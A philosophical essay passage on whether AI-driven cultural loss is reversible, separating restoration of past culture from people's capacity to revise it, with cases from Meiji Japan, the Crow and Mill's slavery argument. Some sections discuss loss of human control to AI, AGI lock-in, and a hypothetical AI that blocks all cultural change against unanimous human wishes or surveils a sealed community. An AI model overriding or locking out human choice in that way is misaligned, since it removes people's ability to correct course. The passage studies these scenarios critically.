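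History is still important. Matthes thinks that historical objects give people a connection with the past that they could not have in any other way. No one can turn a new desk into the one at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence. But he thinks a difference in history matters only when people have reason to value what differs, and someone has to argue for that case by case. For example, a man who kept every object he had ever touched because each had a unique past would be making a mistake about value.

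Elliot's defender could still try to single out AI by pointing to the origin of its songs. Some listeners will value a wedding song less if a machine composed it than if an aunt did. This may be a good reason to prefer songs by people, but it doesn't show that the change is irreversible, since the villagers could start composing again next week.

### A standard that some changes can meet

Environmental philosophers distinguish between valuing nature for its present properties, such as diversity, and valuing it partly for its history. *Historical Environmental Values* (Scoville 2013) says that people who take the historical view must specify which history counts, how it should guide decisions and how much it weighs against present qualities. The same demands apply to culture, and a workable standard of restoration can meet them by treating the layers differently.

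A cultural state counts as restored if people again carry on the practice as part of ordinary life, can do it unaided, match the original in features specified beforehand, and understand what it meant to those who did it before. A choir that mimes to a recording does not qualify, because it is not singing unaided. The features are specified beforehand so that villagers who grow used to rough imitations do not lower the standard. The people who choose the features should include some who know the original, or should at least work from what earlier singers said mattered. A secular village can restore a hymn if the singers know what believers meant by it, even if they do not believe it themselves.

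Restoring an earlier state of a culture does not require that the culture was passed down without a break. If there was a break, an honest account of the restoration includes it as a separate and permanent loss. How much that loss matters depends on how much the people concerned valued continuity.

By this standard, Hebrew has been restored as a language of daily life but not as the language of the Bible, because the grammar and pronunciation the revivalists specified did not fully return. Ise after 1585 meets the standard for craft. Whether it does so for meaning depends on how well today's priests and pilgrims understand their predecessors. MacIntyre's survivors fall far short of the standard. The thirteenth-century Izumo sanctuary can't meet it at present, because nobody knows which features to specify.

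Reasonable people will disagree about which features of a culture must return for it to count as restored. Once they have specified those features, whether restoration is possible depends on facts such as whether recordings and teachers exist, and AI can make both more or less available.

### What lossless copies would save

AI might destroy practices faster than earlier technologies did, but also make them much easier to restore. Cheap transcription and translation could let more people use archives that few can use now, and an AI tutor could compare a learner's singing with archived recordings as often as the learner liked.

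Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, describe a far more powerful kind of preservation. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They are concerned with lock-in and want to show that institutions could pursue fixed values for millions of years. Applying their ideas to reviving a village's songs goes beyond that purpose, but the technical argument carries over easily.

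Restoring an earlier state of a culture starts with keeping redundant copies of its records. Suppose that each stored copy of a bit has a probability *p* of being wrong, and that errors in different copies are independent. With three copies and a majority vote, the result is wrong only if at least two copies are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. If *p* is one in a hundred, the vote fails about three times in ten thousand. With five copies it fails about once in a hundred thousand, and the risk keeps falling exponentially as the number of copies grows. Better error-correcting codes can make the chance of error in long messages arbitrarily small while using only a fixed multiple of the storage space. However, errors in copies on the same computer may not be independent, since a meteor that hits the computer damages them all. If copies are kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe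 or a deliberate act could destroy every one.

Copying keeps records from decaying, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that writing preserves too little. Nobody can now find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about the moral questions that new technologies raise, because they did not write down enough of their views. Preserved minds could fill that gap. One option is whole-brain emulation, a working simulation of a particular person's brain. The other is an AI that has spent a long time with the people concerned, learning how they would want their ideas applied in unusual cases. Neither exists in the form Finnveden and colleagues describe, but they think emulation could plausibly follow soon after AGI.

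Of the five layers, this would save records most completely, but only from the day someone starts to keep them, so it could not recover lullabies that nobody recorded. AI may make such gaps harder to see. Visitors can see from the five models at Izumo that the experts don't know what the sanctuary looked like. An AI system, however, could produce a single convincing reconstruction, and a village could adopt an invented lullaby as its own. Restorers would need to mark which parts they had inferred.

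The gain could also be large for skills. A preserved master singer could correct a pupil's breathing and explain a mistake, which no recording can do. The village would have its teacher back, though its pupils would still have to practise for years.

Meaning is where preserved minds would improve most on paper. One preserved chemist could put MacIntyre's survivors right, provided that they asked and were willing to believe the answer. Perfect storage does not guarantee a faithful guide, however. A mind that goes on learning may come to see things differently, even if every bit is copied correctly, and *AGI and Lock-in* treats this drift as less certain to be solved than the storage problem. One of its suggestions is to consult a fresh copy of the original whenever a hard question comes up. A singer restored in this way would remember exactly what the songs meant in her youth, but would have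 to be told everything about the village that now wants to sing them. (A community that used such copies to keep its culture exactly as it was, with nobody allowed to alter it, would have a different problem.)

Whether lossless copying could preserve descent depends on what counts as a link in the line. If a girl learns a song from an emulation of her great-grandmother, who learned it from her own mother, she has a much closer connection to the earlier singers than a recording would give her. Someone who values being taught by a living person would still say the line had ended. Better error correction can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the villagers value in the line.

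Storage does almost nothing to preserve living practice. Even a thousand preserved singers performing for one another would not restore a village's custom of singing at its weddings. For that, people have to want the songs and find time for them, and enough of their neighbours have to want them too. For over 1,700 years many Jews could read Hebrew texts, but no child spoke Hebrew as a mother tongue until families in Palestine began to raise children in it.

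## The human capacity to choose and revise culture

The *capacity to revise* a culture has five parts: knowing that alternatives exist, having the skill to practise them, being able to judge them, being able to agree with others on a change, and having enough power for the change to take effect. The families who first raised their children in Hebrew had all five, none of which an archive could have given them. They knew that Jews might speak Hebrew at home, and enough of them could speak it to pass it on. They judged it worth the trouble, found neighbours who agreed, and had enough say over their own homes and schools to carry out the plan.

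A community can get stuck if it lacks any one of these parts. In the imaginary village, people might remember the old wedding songs, sing them well and prefer them to the AI music, yet never go back to them because each family is waiting for another to start. One part can only partly make up for another. For example, a village with money can hire a singing teacher, but the money won't help if people have never heard that weddings used to have singers.

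### Rawls, Mill and Kymlicka on revision

Philosophers have already described much of this capacity. In *Justice as Fairness*, John Rawls (1985) ascribes to every citizen of a democracy a capacity "to form, to revise, and rationally to pursue" a conception of the good, meaning a view of what is valuable in life. He distinguishes this capacity from the particular conception a citizen holds at any given time. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his aims and character changed so deeply that people might call him a different man. But a citizen who converts today keeps the same property, rights and duties, because these depend on having the capacity to form a conception of the good, whatever that conception is.

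The same distinction applies to a whole culture. Its songs, beliefs and customs can change almost completely while its people remain able to change them again, and people could lose that ability even if none of those things changed.

Rawls gives little help in telling whether people still have the power, because he assumes that citizens have enough of it to cooperate fully in society. He sets severe disability aside and asks what justice requires among citizens who have that much. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill asked how people might lose the power. He compared mental and moral powers to muscles, which improve only with use. Someone who plans his own life has to observe, foresee, gather material, decide and stick to the decision, while someone who lets the world choose for him needs only to imitate. Mill therefore wanted "experiments of living", in which people try unusual ways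 of life at their own risk and others can see how they turn out. He also imagined machines in human form that could build houses, try court cases and say prayers. He thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss, however well the machines worked.

Mill also saw that a culture can change constantly without anybody choosing much. People in his day had given up the fixed costumes of their ancestors, but they still all dressed alike, and the fashion changed once or twice a year. An AI service that gave the village a new style of wedding music every season would produce this kind of change.

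Mill went further and argued that resistance to uniformity can succeed only in its early stages, because people soon become "unable to conceive diversity" once they stop seeing it. This is an early claim about irreversibility, and the evidence for it is poor. His main example was China, which he wrongly described as stationary for thousands of years. He feared that Europe would follow. Europeans have since transformed their religion, family life and politics, so either the uniformity did not arrive or it did not stop people from revising their culture. It remains plausible that people find it harder to want what they have never seen, but Mill overestimated how quickly and completely this would happen.

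The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka calls culture a *context of choice* because it offers people options and makes those options meaningful. De Schutter's *The Liberal Linguistic Turn* quotes his remark that in deciding how to live "we do not start de novo". For example, a teenager can seriously consider becoming a wedding singer only where weddings have singers and guests care how they sing.

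In *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, Kymlicka looks back on his first book and restates its distinction between a culture's structure and its character. People have an interest in protecting the structure from outside threats, but the same interest requires that members be free to change the character. He agrees with critics that he never said precisely where one ends and the other begins. The distinction is still useful because it separates changes that members make to their own culture from changes that others make for them.

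A common objection to Kymlicka is that any culture could serve as a context of choice, so people have no special claim to their own. De Schutter illustrates it with the French revolutionaries, who believed that language shapes what people can think and choose, and concluded that the state should stamp out local dialects. The abbé Grégoire presented a report on how to do this to the National Convention in 1794. De Schutter replies that adults have already built their lives around the options of a particular culture, so forcing them into another one harms them. But he accepts that this argument protects only people now living and does not rule out slow change across generations.

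If that is right, a culture made largely by AI could also serve as a context of choice for the villagers' grandchildren, as long as it offered them real alternatives and they could change it. Even if AI had made most of their songs, they would not necessarily have lost the capacity to revise their culture.

### How AI could weaken or strengthen each part

Knowledge of alternatives is the part of this capacity that AI could improve most easily. In one afternoon, a villager could ask how people sing at weddings in Georgia or Mali, hear examples and read the words in translation. But she has to think of asking, and she may never do so if a recommendation system keeps supplying music like the music she already plays. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) also worry about how few companies supply the models, citing an estimate that three had 88% of the market for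 selling language models to businesses by late 2025. They expect similar models with overlapping training data to share the same blind spots. Because the estimate covers business customers, it is only indirect evidence about the variety of culture that reaches ordinary people.

Skills need practice, and people get less of it when AI does the work. Experiments have measured some loss of skill after people use AI, but not every lost skill matters. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, and they manage fine with matches. Revising a culture takes the skills that its alternatives would require, so if the villagers want singers back, someone has to be able to sing or learn to.

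The skills people gain when working with AI also depend on how they use it. Chin and colleagues describe research by Randazzo and others on management consultants. Some consultants worked through every stage of a problem with AI and became better at using it. Others gave it selected tasks, used their own judgement and improved in their own field. Those who handed over the thinking as well as the work gained neither kind of skill. Schools already manage a similar risk with calculators by teaching arithmetic first.

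An organisation that has handed too much work to AI can still turn back while skilled people are available. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service with an AI system that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service quality then fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to hiring people again. It could do this because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers' questions. A village whose last singing teacher has died has no similar supply of skilled people to hire from.

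Judgement is harder to protect, because a person whose judgement has shifted may feel that she has simply changed her mind. Chin and colleagues cite controlled debates in which GPT-4, now an old model, was more persuasive than human opponents when it had a few basic facts about the people it was debating. The same ability could help people to think. An AI adviser might set out the best case against what a user already believes, or work out what people would lose from a proposed change. Mill would presumably have approved of an adviser that made people reason and disliked one that gave them conclusions, but many users will prefer the conclusions because they are quicker.

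AI could also make it easier for people to agree. Suppose that most villagers privately want live singing but assume that the others like the AI music. An AI system could quickly correct this mistake by asking everyone and reporting the result. Chin and colleagues mention designs for promoting posts that appeal to people across political divides, and AI tools that help large numbers of people deliberate. Feeds that aim only to hold attention tend to promote divisive material instead. Personalised culture can also make agreement harder, because villagers who each listen only to songs made for them have little music in common to discuss, let alone change together.

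People need power to put an agreement into effect. AI could give a small community abilities that only rich organisations used to have, such as making films in its own dialect or preparing a legal case against a large company. But people have often forced changes by refusing to work, and a strike by wedding singers, for example, would achieve little if machines could replace them. The argument about gradual disempowerment is most worrying for culture here, because companies and governments that no longer need people's labour have less reason to give way to them. Even a better-informed population might then be unable to make the changes it wants.

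### Having, using and sharing the capacity

A village that sings the same songs for two centuries may be able to change them but see no reason to. A lack of change is therefore weak evidence that a society has lost the capacity to change, and the changing fashions Mill describes are similarly weak evidence that the capacity exists. However, Mill's comparison with muscles suggests that people who never use the capacity will eventually have less of it. How much use it needs is an open question. Societies do not have to overturn their customs every generation to maintain it, and small choices about festivals or school lessons may be enough.

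People may also have a right to change something without being able to. In May 2026, on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler with a slogan that many Koreans read as mocking the pro-democracy movement. Chin and colleagues report that, according to the company's investigation, staff had asked an AI tool for a rhyming phrase. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, none raised the historical problem, and someone reportedly added the slogan later without sending it for approval. On paper, the company had ample capacity to stop the campaign, but its approval process did not work.

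The gap between formal and effective capacity matters for a challenge from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, which *Cultural Success* describes. On this view, cultures do best when individuals are free to adapt them, and the usual liberal rights already provide that freedom. Free speech and free association are necessary, but a village could have both even if nobody there knew an alternative, could sing one or had time to organise. Whether the usual rights are enough depends on how much of each of the five parts of the capacity people actually have.

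Individuals and communities can also differ in what they are able to change. The power Rawls describes belongs to individual citizens, and one villager may have it in full. She can learn the old songs, think hard about them and decide she wants them at her wedding. But she can't revive the village's custom alone, because a custom needs other people. The village may be able to revive the singing even if most villagers can't hold a tune, as long as a few can sing and the rest support them. So giving everyone an excellent AI adviser would not guarantee that people could change anything together.

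### Control as setting and resetting goals

Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, for instance, because it will happen whatever people do. Most writing about "loss of control" asks whether people can restrain an AI system, but on this definition people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control over its work, even though no machine is running the court.

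It is usually clear who sets the goals of a person or a company, but humanity has no central authority or agreed list of aims. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Chin and colleagues describe control at this scale as a shared ability to "set and reset goals" that determine the kind of future people will live in. Their best example is the ozone layer. After people found that CFCs, a group of industrial chemicals, were thinning it, governments agreed to ban them and enforced the ban. The layer is gradually recovering.

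The word "reset" matters because an agent may be very good at reaching a goal that it can no longer drop. Chin and colleagues give the example of a tourist who refuses to leave a blocked road and so misses a flight. A society could similarly become ever more efficient at supplying cheap, popular songs while losing any means of deciding that it wanted something else. Other failures are broader. A parliament may be deadlocked on one bill but able to pass the rest, and a patient in a coma can set no goals at all. The patient may recover, however, so even a complete loss of the ability to set goals need not be permanent. (A patient has doctors, while humanity as a whole has nobody outside it to help.)

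The definition is hard to apply to humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues say that control is active and can't come about by chance, but they also describe humanity's goals as emerging without anyone setting them. Goals that merely emerge would not amount to control by their own standard. The two ideas are consistent only if people can sometimes notice where their culture is heading and do something about it, as they did with CFCs. In that case, humanity's control is occasional and incomplete. Chin and colleagues add that its loss "may be irreversible" in extreme scenarios, but their framework explains how control fails and does not show that people could never regain it.

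### An index of human influence

Anyone who wants to protect human influence over culture would like to measure it. Subramanyam Sahoo proposes a way in *Memetic Capture*. The *Cultural Human Influence Index* is a weighted sum of four smaller indices, each between 0 and 1:

Index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

Sahoo wants assemblies of citizens, drawn by lot from different cultural communities, to set the four weights, which add up to 1. If any of the smaller indices fell by more than an agreed amount within a year, there would be an official review in which the companies using the AI would have to justify themselves.

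The table works through an invented country.

| Index | Method | Invented figures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 1 minus AI's share of people's attention, averaged across kinds of culture | AI has 50% of music, 40% of stories and 20% of news, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.65 |
| Selection | Share of decisions about what to distribute that people meaningfully oversee, weighted by audience | 25% on streaming services, which have 80% of the audience; 100% on radio and in print, which have the rest | 0.40 |
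| Participation | Share of social time that people spend with people | 75% with people, 25% with AI | 0.75 |
| Diversity | Variety of AI output divided by variety of human output, with a maximum of 1 | 16 equally common styles from AI, 32 from people | 0.80 |

The diversity score is 0.80, even though the AI culture has half as many styles, because Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which for *n* equally common styles is log₂ *n*. The entropy is 4 for the AI output and 5 for the human output, and 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. If all four weights are 0.25, the country scores (0.65 + 0.40 + 0.75 + 0.80) ÷ 4 = 0.65.

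Suppose a second country has the same figures. In the first, contracts with AI song services last a year, schools teach singing and parliament can change the rules for recommendation systems. In the second, the contracts last thirty years, nobody teaches singing and the government ignores petitions. Both countries score 0.65 because the formula doesn't account for what would happen if people tried to change course.

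A country could score close to 1 even though its citizens can revise almost nothing in their culture. In an extreme case, priests might choose every song and jail anyone who proposes a new one. The country would still score close to 1 if it used hardly any AI and the little AI output it had was as varied as its narrow human culture.

The score can even rise as a culture gets poorer. If the first country's people went from 32 styles to 16 while the AI output stayed the same, the diversity score would rise to 1 and the whole index to 0.70. Sahoo recognises that the human baseline may shrink and says the assemblies would then have to recalibrate their minimum for diversity. But the assemblies' values could shift too, since according to Sahoo, cultural loss is hard to notice because it changes what people want. If members stopped caring who selects their culture and moved that weight to participation,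 the first country's original score would rise from 0.65 to about 0.74 with no change in how anyone lived.

The selection index comes closest to measuring a capacity. It counts human oversight only if the overseers have the authority to override an algorithm and do so often enough. However, the overseers may be a company's editors or a government's censors, whose power to change a playlist does not give the public the power to change it.

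Sahoo seems aware that human share is not the only thing worth keeping. A community might legitimately choose more AI culture and so lower its score. He thinks policy should respect that choice while maintaining "the infrastructure for future course-correction", which the index does not measure. A better test might be to pick a modest change that a community says it wants, such as live music at half its festivals, watch the community attempt it without helping, and record how far it gets and where it stalls. Such a test would be slow and reveal little about large changes, but it could distinguish the two countries. Sahoo's index may still be useful as an early warning, since people who make and select less of their culture probably get less practice at revising it.

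### Whether anyone ever steered culture

Nobody planned English grammar or decided what people would find funny. Some critics conclude that people never controlled culture and so can't lose control of it. Chin and colleagues discuss a sophisticated version of this view by Watson and Brezovec, who compare political systems to turbulent ecologies that outsiders can disturb but never control.

Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system works and shaping its conditions instead of giving it orders. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. A shepherd with a dog, for example, can bring a flock home without directing each sheep. Large moral changes have come about in a similar way. Rawls observes that people once argued openly for religious persecution and slavery, and that hardly anyone will now defend either. Nobody directed those changes from start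 to finish, but preachers, campaigners, rebels and legislators deliberately pushed for them.

Some of the historical evidence that people can steer culture is weaker than it looks. Chin and colleagues suggest that Christianity grew in third-century Rome partly because Christians nursed plague victims and the population saw that their way of life was better. But if nursing saved lives, more Christians would also have survived, whether or not anyone compared the two ways of life. A culture can improve simply because people with better customs survive, which requires no capacity to revise it. The same process eliminated the Xhosa cattle-killing prophecy.

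The critics are right that nobody has ever steered culture as a whole. People's capacity to choose and revise it has always been partial and very unequal. Rawls notes that slave societies did not count enslaved people as able to make claims of their own, so humanity as a whole had far less control than its most powerful members did. Anyone who warns that AI will end human control over culture should compare the future with this limited and unequal control, and say whose capacity is at stake. But even a partial capacity is worth keeping, since it allowed people to end slavery even though they could not plan their language.

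### Judging a culture from inside it

The other objection is that people judge a culture by standards they learned from it. A villager who grew up on AI music judges wedding songs by the taste that music gave her. If she decides to keep it, she is in a sense approving her culture by its own standards. In *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, Kymlicka describes as commonplace the related complaint that liberals ignore how deeply people are "embedded" in their social roles and relationships. If every standard comes from some culture, people may have no neutral capacity to judge one.

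Rawls concedes much of this. His theory starts inside the democratic tradition, and he accepts that people may find it unthinkable to stand apart from their deepest religious or moral convictions. But he thinks they can revise some of their beliefs without standing outside all of them. They can treat a few firm convictions as "provisional fixed points", test other beliefs against them and adjust until the whole fits together better. A villager might notice that she values hospitality and that guests at an AI-scored wedding have nothing to do. Hospitality and the wedding are both part of her culture, but she can still use the value to criticise the wedding.

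To choose and revise culture, a person needs some variety to work with, such as old recordings, a neighbouring village with different habits, or a relative who disagrees with everyone else. Someone who has heard both live singing and AI music can compare them, so she is better placed to choose than someone who has heard only one, though neither judges from a neutral position. The capacity to choose therefore comes in degrees, and it can shrink even if no one was ever perfectly neutral.

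The objection does rule out any neutral test of whether a community has revised its culture well. It also shows that the capacity to revise a culture depends partly on that culture. Kymlicka accepts the philosopher Charles Taylor's "social thesis", that people become able to choose their own way of life only in a certain kind of society and culture. Some cultural losses are therefore more dangerous than others. Losing the habit of disagreeing in public, or forgetting that anyone had ever lived differently, would weaken the villagers' ability to change their culture much more than losing their wedding songs would.

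## Cases where restoration and the capacity to revise come apart

A people can lose an earlier state of its culture, its capacity to revise culture, both, or neither. The table gives an example of each.

| | People can still revise their culture | People can barely revise it, or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| They have the earlier state or could restore it | English theatre after 1660 | A sealed religious community; a 1990 that AI enforces |
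| They could not restore it | Japan after 1868 | The Crow after the buffalo |

English theatre is the easy case because people could both restore it and keep revising it. Parliament closed the playhouses in 1642, and they did not properly reopen until 1660. The old plays had survived in print and some of the old actors were still alive to perform them, so audiences got back something close to what they had lost. People then went on changing it. For instance, women began to play the female parts, which boys had played before.

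### Meiji Japan

In 1868 a group of samurai, mostly from a few western domains, overthrew the shogunate, the military government that had ruled Japan for more than two and a half centuries. They described this as a restoration of the emperor's ancient rule. Within ten years they had abolished the domains, as well as the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords in public.

Japan's samurai order can no longer be restored. Swordsmiths still work there and the archives are full of records, but if enthusiasts swore loyalty to a lord today, the oath would not give them land, rank or a duty to fight.

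Japan's new rulers kept revising their own choices. They modelled the army on France's and then on Germany's. They adopted a largely French civil code, but parliament postponed it because of strong opposition, and its 1898 replacement drew more on German drafts. Schools that had used translated Western textbooks in the 1870s were teaching Confucian loyalty again by 1890.

However, only some Japanese people made these choices. About one person in a hundred could vote in the first national election, in 1890. Farmers had rioted against conscription and the new schools, and in 1877 an army of conscripts crushed a samurai rebellion. The Ainu, the Indigenous people of the north, lost land to settlers, while officials banned some of their customs and had Ainu children taught in Japanese. Even the leaders acted under threat, since American warships had forced the country to open its ports.

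Only a small elite in Japan had the capacity to revise throughout, so it is misleading to say that "Japan" kept it. Other people gained a share later, including all adult men in 1925 and women after the Second World War. Still, the case shows that people can lose an old order without losing the ability to choose the next one. For the Ainu, the same decades belong in the bottom right of the table.

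### A sealed community

An essay on AI and cultural isolation describes the opposite case, a group of Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000 who still teach their children that the Earth is a few thousand years old. The scenario leaves out the more familiar dangers, since no AI has seized power, no dictator has emerged, and everyone has enough to live on.

The essay predicts that AI will make the outside world more frightening, because media and manipulators will be much better at changing people's minds, and that it will also make isolation easier. Parents who want to shield their children today have to vet every book, put up with second-rate novels and accept that the children may struggle to find work. An AI could write any number of gripping novels that fit the family's faith, teach advanced mathematics without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends. If people also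 stop dying of old age, the elders who made the rules will never have to hand over control to anyone younger.

Such a community keeps its culture intact. The parents have used their capacity to revise it by considering and rejecting the alternatives. Their children never get the chance, because they do not know what the alternatives are and the AI would detect a doubt before a friend did.

A community can keep to old ways and still be able to revise them. Amish congregations in North America are very conservative, but their members regularly discuss the rules they live by, and many congregations have gradually accepted some new technology. Their young people choose whether to be baptised, and some leave.

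Optimists reply that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence, so the isolation would eventually end. The essay argues instead that most people, if forced to choose, would keep a belief central to their identity and give up the principle of believing what a better-informed version of themselves would believe. It offers no data for this guess about psychology. The isolation would also have to withstand the curiosity of young people for a thousand years, but if AI can watch everyone all the time, that is less far-fetched than it would have been for any earlier sect.

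To remedy a milder version of the problem, Mill wanted the state to examine every child once a year. He thought parents were wrong to treat control over their children as part of their own liberty. On religion and other disputed subjects, the examiners would ask only which opinions people hold and on what grounds. A homeschooled child could pass without giving up any belief, but would have to know that other people think the Earth is billions of years old. The exam would restore the child's knowledge of alternatives, but it would do less for the child's judgement if an AI tutor had already prepared an answer to every doubt.

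### 1990 for ever

The homeschoolers' children mainly lack knowledge, but a thought experiment can remove only the power to revise. Suppose an AI exactly restores one country's 1990 culture. The same songs are in the charts, people find their way with paper maps, and everyone understands the jokes as people did then. This would pass a demanding test of restoration that covers skills and meaning as well as records.

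The AI then blocks every departure from the culture of 1990. It shuts off a band's amplifiers if the band writes a new song, and replaces an unfamiliar opinion in a newspaper with an old column. Even if the inhabitants remember later decades, prefer them and unanimously agree to move on, the AI still stops them. Such control might last for millions of years if *AGI and Lock-in* is right about institutions built on AGI.

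Someone might object that a country unable to move past the culture of 1990 would not really have that culture, because every country in 1990 could still change. In the real 1990, the Berlin Wall had just fallen and Tim Berners-Lee was writing the first web browser. People could surprise one another, and by the following year they had changed their culture.

Restoration should be distinguished from the capacity to revise because an AI could return a culture to its 1990 state while taking away people's ability to change it. If the inhabitants liked the culture of 1990, they might not notice the loss for years.

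### The Crow after the buffalo

Both losses can happen together. The philosopher Jonathan Lear studied such a case in *Radical Hope* (2006). The Crow lived by hunting buffalo on the northern plains of North America and fought other tribes to hold their territory. In the 1880s, with the buffalo almost gone, they settled on a reservation in Montana under pressure from the United States government. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to a white writer in the late 1920s and said of the time after the buffalo were gone, "After this nothing happened."

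Lear asks what this would mean if it were literally true, and Charles Taylor's 2007 review of the book in The New York Review of Books explains the answer. A *coup* was a recognised act of bravery. In the most important kind, a warrior planted a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and then had to hold that line or die. On the reservation a man could still push a stick into the earth, but without wars between tribes this could not count as a coup, or even as a failed attempt at one. Lear compares a customer who can't order a buffalo burger because the restaurant has run out of buffalo with someone who can't order one because restaurants no longer exist, so nothing anyone says could count as ordering.

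Taylor thinks people in modern societies find this loss hard to imagine because their lives have so many separate parts. If every concert hall closed, a violinist would suffer badly but could still be a parent, a churchgoer or an activist. Among the Crow, almost every part of life involved war. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, and people prayed mainly for success in war.

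As a boy, Plenty Coups went into the wilderness to seek a vision, as was the custom, and had a dream that seemed to foretell the end of the Crow way of life. In the dream he was advised to be like the chickadee, a small bird the Crow admired for listening to others and learning from their successes and failures. As chief he sided with the United States against rival tribes, encouraged farming and urged young people to get an education. He told them that white people could use what they knew to oppress the Crow, but not if the Crow learned it too. In the early twentieth century he led delegations that successfully lobbied in Washington for the Crow to keep control of large territories.

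His story suggests that people can keep revising a culture after some of its central ideas have stopped working. A Crow man could no longer use the old idea of courage to decide what to do, yet Plenty Coups found a way forward and persuaded others to take it. Lear calls his attitude *radical hope*, hope for a good future that a person does not yet have the concepts to describe.

The Crow had lost the setting in which coups made sense, but Plenty Coups could still draw on the practice of seeking guidance in dreams, the chickadee as a model, and people's trust in him as chief. The case therefore shows that the capacity to revise can outlive many of the ideas people used it on if the practices they revise with survive, but not that it can outlive those practices too.

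The Crow may not have completely lost even their old ideas. Dreyfus (2009), in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear conflates a way of life that has become impossible with one that has become unintelligible. A widower can't have his marriage back but knows why he wants it, while a man who has fallen out of love may be baffled that he ever felt it. The Crow could still judge their new life against the old one if the old one had only become impossible, but if it had become unintelligible, they could no longer consider it an alternative.

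Plenty Coups seems closer to the widower, since he told his biographer that he could say much more about war and horse-stealing. Lear's *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009) says that people overlook a breakdown in *practical* intelligibility because they treat the problem as one of theoretical understanding. Presumably an old man could explain exactly what a coup was and still not be able to use the idea to decide what to do the next day.

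A more serious doubt is whether the Crow chose at all. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Chokr develops this into an objection in a review that shares the book's title, *Radical Hope*, and asks whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be Crow. They certainly had little power, and they chose among options the government had narrowed by force, which is why the table puts them among people who could barely revise their culture. Whether today's Crow are "still Crow" depends on the standard of sameness, and their own view should count for a good deal.

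In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, an interview, Lear describes an exhibition held a century later at the Field Museum in Chicago. It was the first in the museum's history with a Crow curator, Nina Sanders, who had struggled for a year over how to show her people's art and history. At the celebration, a tribal leader told Sanders that she had counted coups. Lear says that nobody in the old warrior culture could have foreseen this use of the words. The Crow had chosen a new use for the idea without bringing back the old practice.

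This is still one case, and Lear chose it because it was remarkable. He says he does not know what Plenty Coups meant. Taylor notes that many other Indigenous communities experienced despair, addiction and children dropping out of school after similar losses, so the Crow example shows what is possible rather than typical.

### Giving the choice away

People could give up the capacity to revise their culture without being forced. Suppose the adults of a country debate for years and then vote, without pressure or deceit, to let an AI that has done well in trials choose their music, stories, customs and school lessons. The vote is irrevocable because its supporters fear that a later generation would spoil things by interfering.

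In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Leaders at Meta and OpenAI rejected that prospect. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task. Axios stood by its report.

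Mill's best-known argument about irrevocable choices concerns a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill normally wants society to leave people's choices alone, because a person's free choice is evidence that they find what they chose desirable or at least bearable. A man who stays in a hard job he could leave gives new evidence of this every day, but the slave gave it only when he sold himself. He can't leave after that, so his staying doesn't show that he finds slavery bearable. Mill concludes that respect for freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free", and that the law should refuse to enforce the contract.

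The argument also applies to the country that handed its culture to AI. Its people may look content thirty years later, but this is poor evidence that the arrangement suits them, because they could not have ended it.

Some philosophers reject Mill's conclusion even for individuals. The libertarian Robert Nozick thought that a free society would allow people to sell themselves into slavery. The best reply to Mill rests on a distinction in *Mill versus paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) between freedom, the opportunity to act on one's desires, and autonomy, the right to make one's own voluntary choices and take responsibility for the results. Stopping someone from making a choice may leave him with more options later, but it takes the decision away from him. On this view, adults who have thought carefully about giving up their say over culture are entitled to do it, even if it turns out to be a mistake.

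This reply is strong for one adult deciding about his own life. It is much weaker for a country, because the vote also binds the people who voted against it and everyone born later. Mill says that nobody should be free to do as he likes when he acts for someone else. Every generation decides a great deal for its children, including their first language and the constitution they grow up under, but children can learn another language and can usually amend the constitution. An irrevocable transfer would also take away the means of changing it.

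*Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism* (Pérez Salazar, 2021) describes a compromise offered by the philosopher C. L. Ten. Ten thinks the trouble with the slave's contract is that it can never end. If the slave could recover his liberty at set intervals, the contract would be much more like others that limit freedom, and he might still choose to serve for life. *Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick, 2014) likewise holds that people can give up the right to direct their own lives only temporarily. A country could follow this rule by handing its culture to AI for ten years at a time. It might renew the arrangement for centuries without losing the capacity to revise, as long as each renewal was put to a genuine vote.

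Mill would probably have wanted more than that. Pérez Salazar points out that in 1871 Mill condemned fixed-term contracts that bound Chinese labourers in America to particular employers, calling them a form of slavery. A right to leave after ten years is little use to someone who has by then forgotten how to live any other way.

### What the capacity needs from the culture

The two kinds of loss can't be completely independent, because the capacity to revise a culture depends partly on that culture. Plenty Coups, for example, needed the custom of dream-seeking. Japan's new rulers needed to know what else was possible, so in 1871 they sent a large mission, including several of the most senior ministers, to study institutions in America and Europe. It was away for almost two years, and its official record filled five volumes.

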